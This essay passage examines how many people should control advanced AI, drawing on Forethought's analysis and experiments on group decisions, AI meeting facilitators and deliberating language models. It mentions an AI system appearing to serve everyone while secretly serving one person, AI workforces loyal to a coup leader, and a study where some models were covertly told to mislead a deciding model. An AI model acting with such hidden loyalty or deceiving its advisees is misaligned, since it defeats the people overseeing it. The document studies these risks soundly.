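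Controllers could also agree to pay for things that they all value a little. Suppose seven controllers each value a unit spent on some shared good 20 percent as much as a unit spent on their own favorite project. If all seven give up one unit for the shared good, each loses 1 and gains 1.4 (seven times 0.2), so they should all agree. At 10 percent, each would gain only 0.7 and the deal would fail. Larger groups can therefore pay for things that their members value less.

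A larger group of controllers is also more likely to include someone who wants to cause great destruction or would threaten to. Forethought thinks it fairly unlikely that one person could do this without the others stopping him. Weighing only these effects, it puts the ideal number of controllers between 10,000 and a million, far more than sit on any board or politburo, but warns that this range depends heavily on guesses.

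All these estimates treat the controllers as if they were as varied as people picked at random from the world's population. Forethought considers this an especially serious weakness for small groups, because people who seize power together are likely to be close-knit and have similar backgrounds. They might all work for the same AI company, for example. Seven such people could offer little more variety than one, and the experiments on polarization suggest that talking together might make them more extreme.

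Forethought suggests that reflection might improve if two unlike groups shared power, such as a company's leaders and a president's officials. But because of the discontinuity effect, such a partnership might be less stable than a committee whose members joined separately.

### The argument for secure power in few hands

Some people who worry about AI argue nearly the opposite, that AI able to invent new weapons or design even better AI would be too dangerous to share widely. If many rivals had it, each would have a reason to strike before the others could, and the most ruthless might win. An attacker would need only one new weapon that defenders failed to stop. Preventing attacks might require surveillance so thorough that whoever ran it would hold concentrated power anyway.

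On this view, past rulers did much of their harm because they feared rivals, needed other people's labor, or believed false reports. A ruler with an honest AI adviser and power that no one could challenge would have none of these problems. He could make everyone else rich while giving up almost nothing, and would have decades to reconsider his mistakes. A small group that cooperated would keep most of these advantages, with less risk that one unusually cruel person would control everything.

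The worry about rivalry is plausible. The claim about secure rulers is harder to assess because no ruler has ever been secure in this sense. In Wildschut and Insko's experiment, players with more power competed more often than weaker ones, which counts slightly against the claim. But the stronger players still faced a rival, so supporters of the argument could reasonably reply that the result doesn't apply to secure rulers.

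A ruler would also have to win this power first. The contest might select for ruthless people, who could do a great deal of damage along the way. Supporters of the argument accept that the transition could be rough, but expect most people to improve once they are safe. If the ruler did not improve, nobody could remove him.

Committee members who are safe from outsiders may still be in danger from one another. The French Committee of Public Safety broke apart a month after the victory at Fleurus, when the foreign danger had receded. As Forethought points out, someone who led a coup with human helpers could later replace even his closest allies with loyal AI systems. Seven controllers could avoid this only by making sure that none of them could take over the AI alone. Until then, they would face the same pressure to strike first that, according to the argument, they would avoid.

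### How AI could change the conditions

Even dictators have needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might refuse an order. Forethought expects that sufficiently advanced AI could replace these people with systems loyal to one person or a small group. If it did, a committee's own members might be the only people left who could refuse.

This would not always strengthen the committee against its leader. In 2023 OpenAI's employees backed the chief executive against the board by threatening to quit. An automated workforce would have obeyed whichever side could actually instruct it. So a committee that wants to restrain its leader would need control of the AI systems as well as the legal right to dismiss him.

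Developers could restore some of the lost resistance. Forethought recommends rules that require AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, and tests to check that they do. It also recommends that no single person direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. But a leader who can rewrite the rules, or choose who tests the systems, could remove this protection more easily than persuade thousands of soldiers.

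The speed of AI systems could also weaken a committee. Forethought expects advanced systems to do a month's or even a year's thinking in a day. A committee that met once a month would then have between 2.5 and 30 years of work to review at each meeting, and could not examine much of it without help from other AI systems. Central bankers can usually reverse a mistake within weeks, but by the time a committee directing AI met again, the systems might have done a great deal of further work based on its mistake.

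Rivalry between developers could make caution look risky. Directors may agree that a model needs another three months of testing, but fear that a less careful company will use those months to get ahead. Answering to shareholders may also make directors more competitive, as answering to a group did in Pinter's experiments. The accord's signatories promise to meet regularly to set common standards, which might help them trust one another. But a company might not keep to a costly standard if it suspected a rival of cheating.

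The members of a committee might also all consult the same AI adviser. Suppose five directors independently judge whether a model is dangerous, and each has an 80 percent chance of being right. A majority will be right 94 percent of the time. If they all instead adopt the opinion of an adviser that is right 80 percent of the time, the committee will be right only 80 percent of the time.

If the adviser were right 97 percent of the time, the directors would do better to follow it. But when it was wrong, they would all make the same mistake, and nobody would be likely to object. Anyone who tampered with the adviser could also mislead the whole committee. Forethought warns that an AI system could appear to serve everyone while secretly serving one person. A committee could reduce this danger by using advisers from several companies, though models trained on similar data may still make similar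 mistakes.

### AI assistants in human meetings

A shared adviser might help a committee if it drew out what each member knew. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* with 414 people in 138 groups of three. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) Each group used text chat to discuss three candidates for a university post. Every member saw the same four facts about each candidate and two that nobody else had, which made the choice a hidden profile.

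In some groups, an AI assistant followed the conversation and wrote messages to everyone, while in others it wrote privately to each member. It could summarize the discussion, encourage a quiet member to speak, or argue for another candidate when the group seemed to be agreeing too soon. It was not told which candidate was best.

Without an assistant, all three members chose the best candidate in 15 of 46 groups (33 percent). With either kind of assistant, they did so in 26 of 46 (57 percent). Groups with a shared assistant mentioned an average of 2.3 privately held facts about the best candidate, versus 1.7 in groups without one. Private assistants did not significantly increase this number.

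The improvement is large, but some of it may reflect agreement rather than better judgment. Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if its vote was unanimous, and groups with assistants were much more likely to vote unanimously. An assistant that persuaded the last member to join two who were already correct would have raised the score. Each member's facts also pointed to a different candidate, which gave these groups an easier start than the groups that almost always failed in Schulz-Hardt's experiment.

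In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied groups in which some members had more power than others. They put 96 Koreans into 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior", and let the seniors decide whether the junior got a bonus. Each group chose someone to promote and a contractor to hire. The researchers gave the seniors reasons to prefer a safe choice and the junior reasons to prefer a bold one.

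Every group made one decision without AI and one with it. In half the groups, an AI system regularly questioned the majority's opinion. In the other half, the AI also rephrased secret messages from the junior member and posted them as its own. The researchers expected this to protect the junior member, since the senior members couldn't tell which objections came from a person.

Juniors felt less safe when the AI passed on their objections as well as making its own. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their psychological safety at 3.17 in that condition, compared with 4.08 when the AI made only its own objections and 4.25 without AI. Juniors watched their arguments fail when the AI presented them as its own, and one senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." When the AI made only its own objections, juniors were more satisfied with the discussion than they were without it. But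 overall, the groups chose what the seniors preferred about 80 percent of the time.

Only twelve juniors used each version of the system, so the exact differences may not be reliable. The result still fits the evidence that people take authentic dissent more seriously than assigned criticism, because hiding the junior's identity also hid the fact that a colleague believed the objection. A committee member who risks prison rather than a small bonus might still prefer anonymity, even if his objection is taken less seriously. But he would have to trust whoever ran the AI not to reveal his messages.

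### Groups made of AI models

AI systems may also deliberate with one another before advising anyone. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues gave six language models moral dilemmas, such as whether to push one person to his death to save five. Each model answered alone and then in groups of two or three copies of itself. The copies discussed each dilemma for six rounds and rated how acceptable the harmful act was.

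All six models accepted direct harm for the greater good more readily in groups than alone, though for GPT-4.1 the increase was significant only in groups of three. Their answers did not change significantly on dilemmas where the harm was less direct, such as harm caused by flipping a switch. Each group consisted of copies of the same model, so differences between the members' values can't explain the choice shift.

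Human groups shift in the same direction because they pay more attention to consequences, according to recent research cited by Keshmirian and colleagues. The models varied more. GPT-4.1 became more likely to break a moral rule when the benefits were large, while Llama 3.3 also became more likely to favor some choices with worse overall results. Knowing only how human groups behave, someone could therefore have predicted the general direction of the models' shift, but not why it happened or how a particular model would behave on other dilemmas.

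*Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) used an arrangement closer to a leader with advisers. One model read the opinions of five others and then answered a question with a known correct answer. The researchers secretly told anywhere from zero to five of the advisers to argue for a wrong answer.

Most of the deciding models could resist one or two misleading advisers, but their accuracy fell sharply with three. One model, Gemma 3 12B, answered fewer than 10 percent of questions correctly when all five advisers misled it. More capable advisers and longer arguments did more damage. A model designed to reason at greater length before answering was similarly vulnerable.

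Deferring to a majority is often sensible, because three competent advisers who agree are usually right. The deciding model had no information showing that the researchers had told the advisers to mislead it. But it could often answer the same questions correctly alone, so it would have done better to check the advisers' reasoning than to follow the majority.

These findings provide little direct evidence about human rulers. The models had no office to lose, supporters to please or years of shared history, all of which affected what Johnson's advisers or Robespierre's colleagues were willing to say. The researchers also wrote the models' instructions. Several of the models are now well behind the best available, so newer ones may behave differently.

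The results matter more for a committee that relies on AI advice. If its AI adviser consults five copies of itself and reports that they all agree, the directors may think they have several independent opinions when they have only one. They could learn more by giving the question to models from different developers and asking to see where the answers differ.
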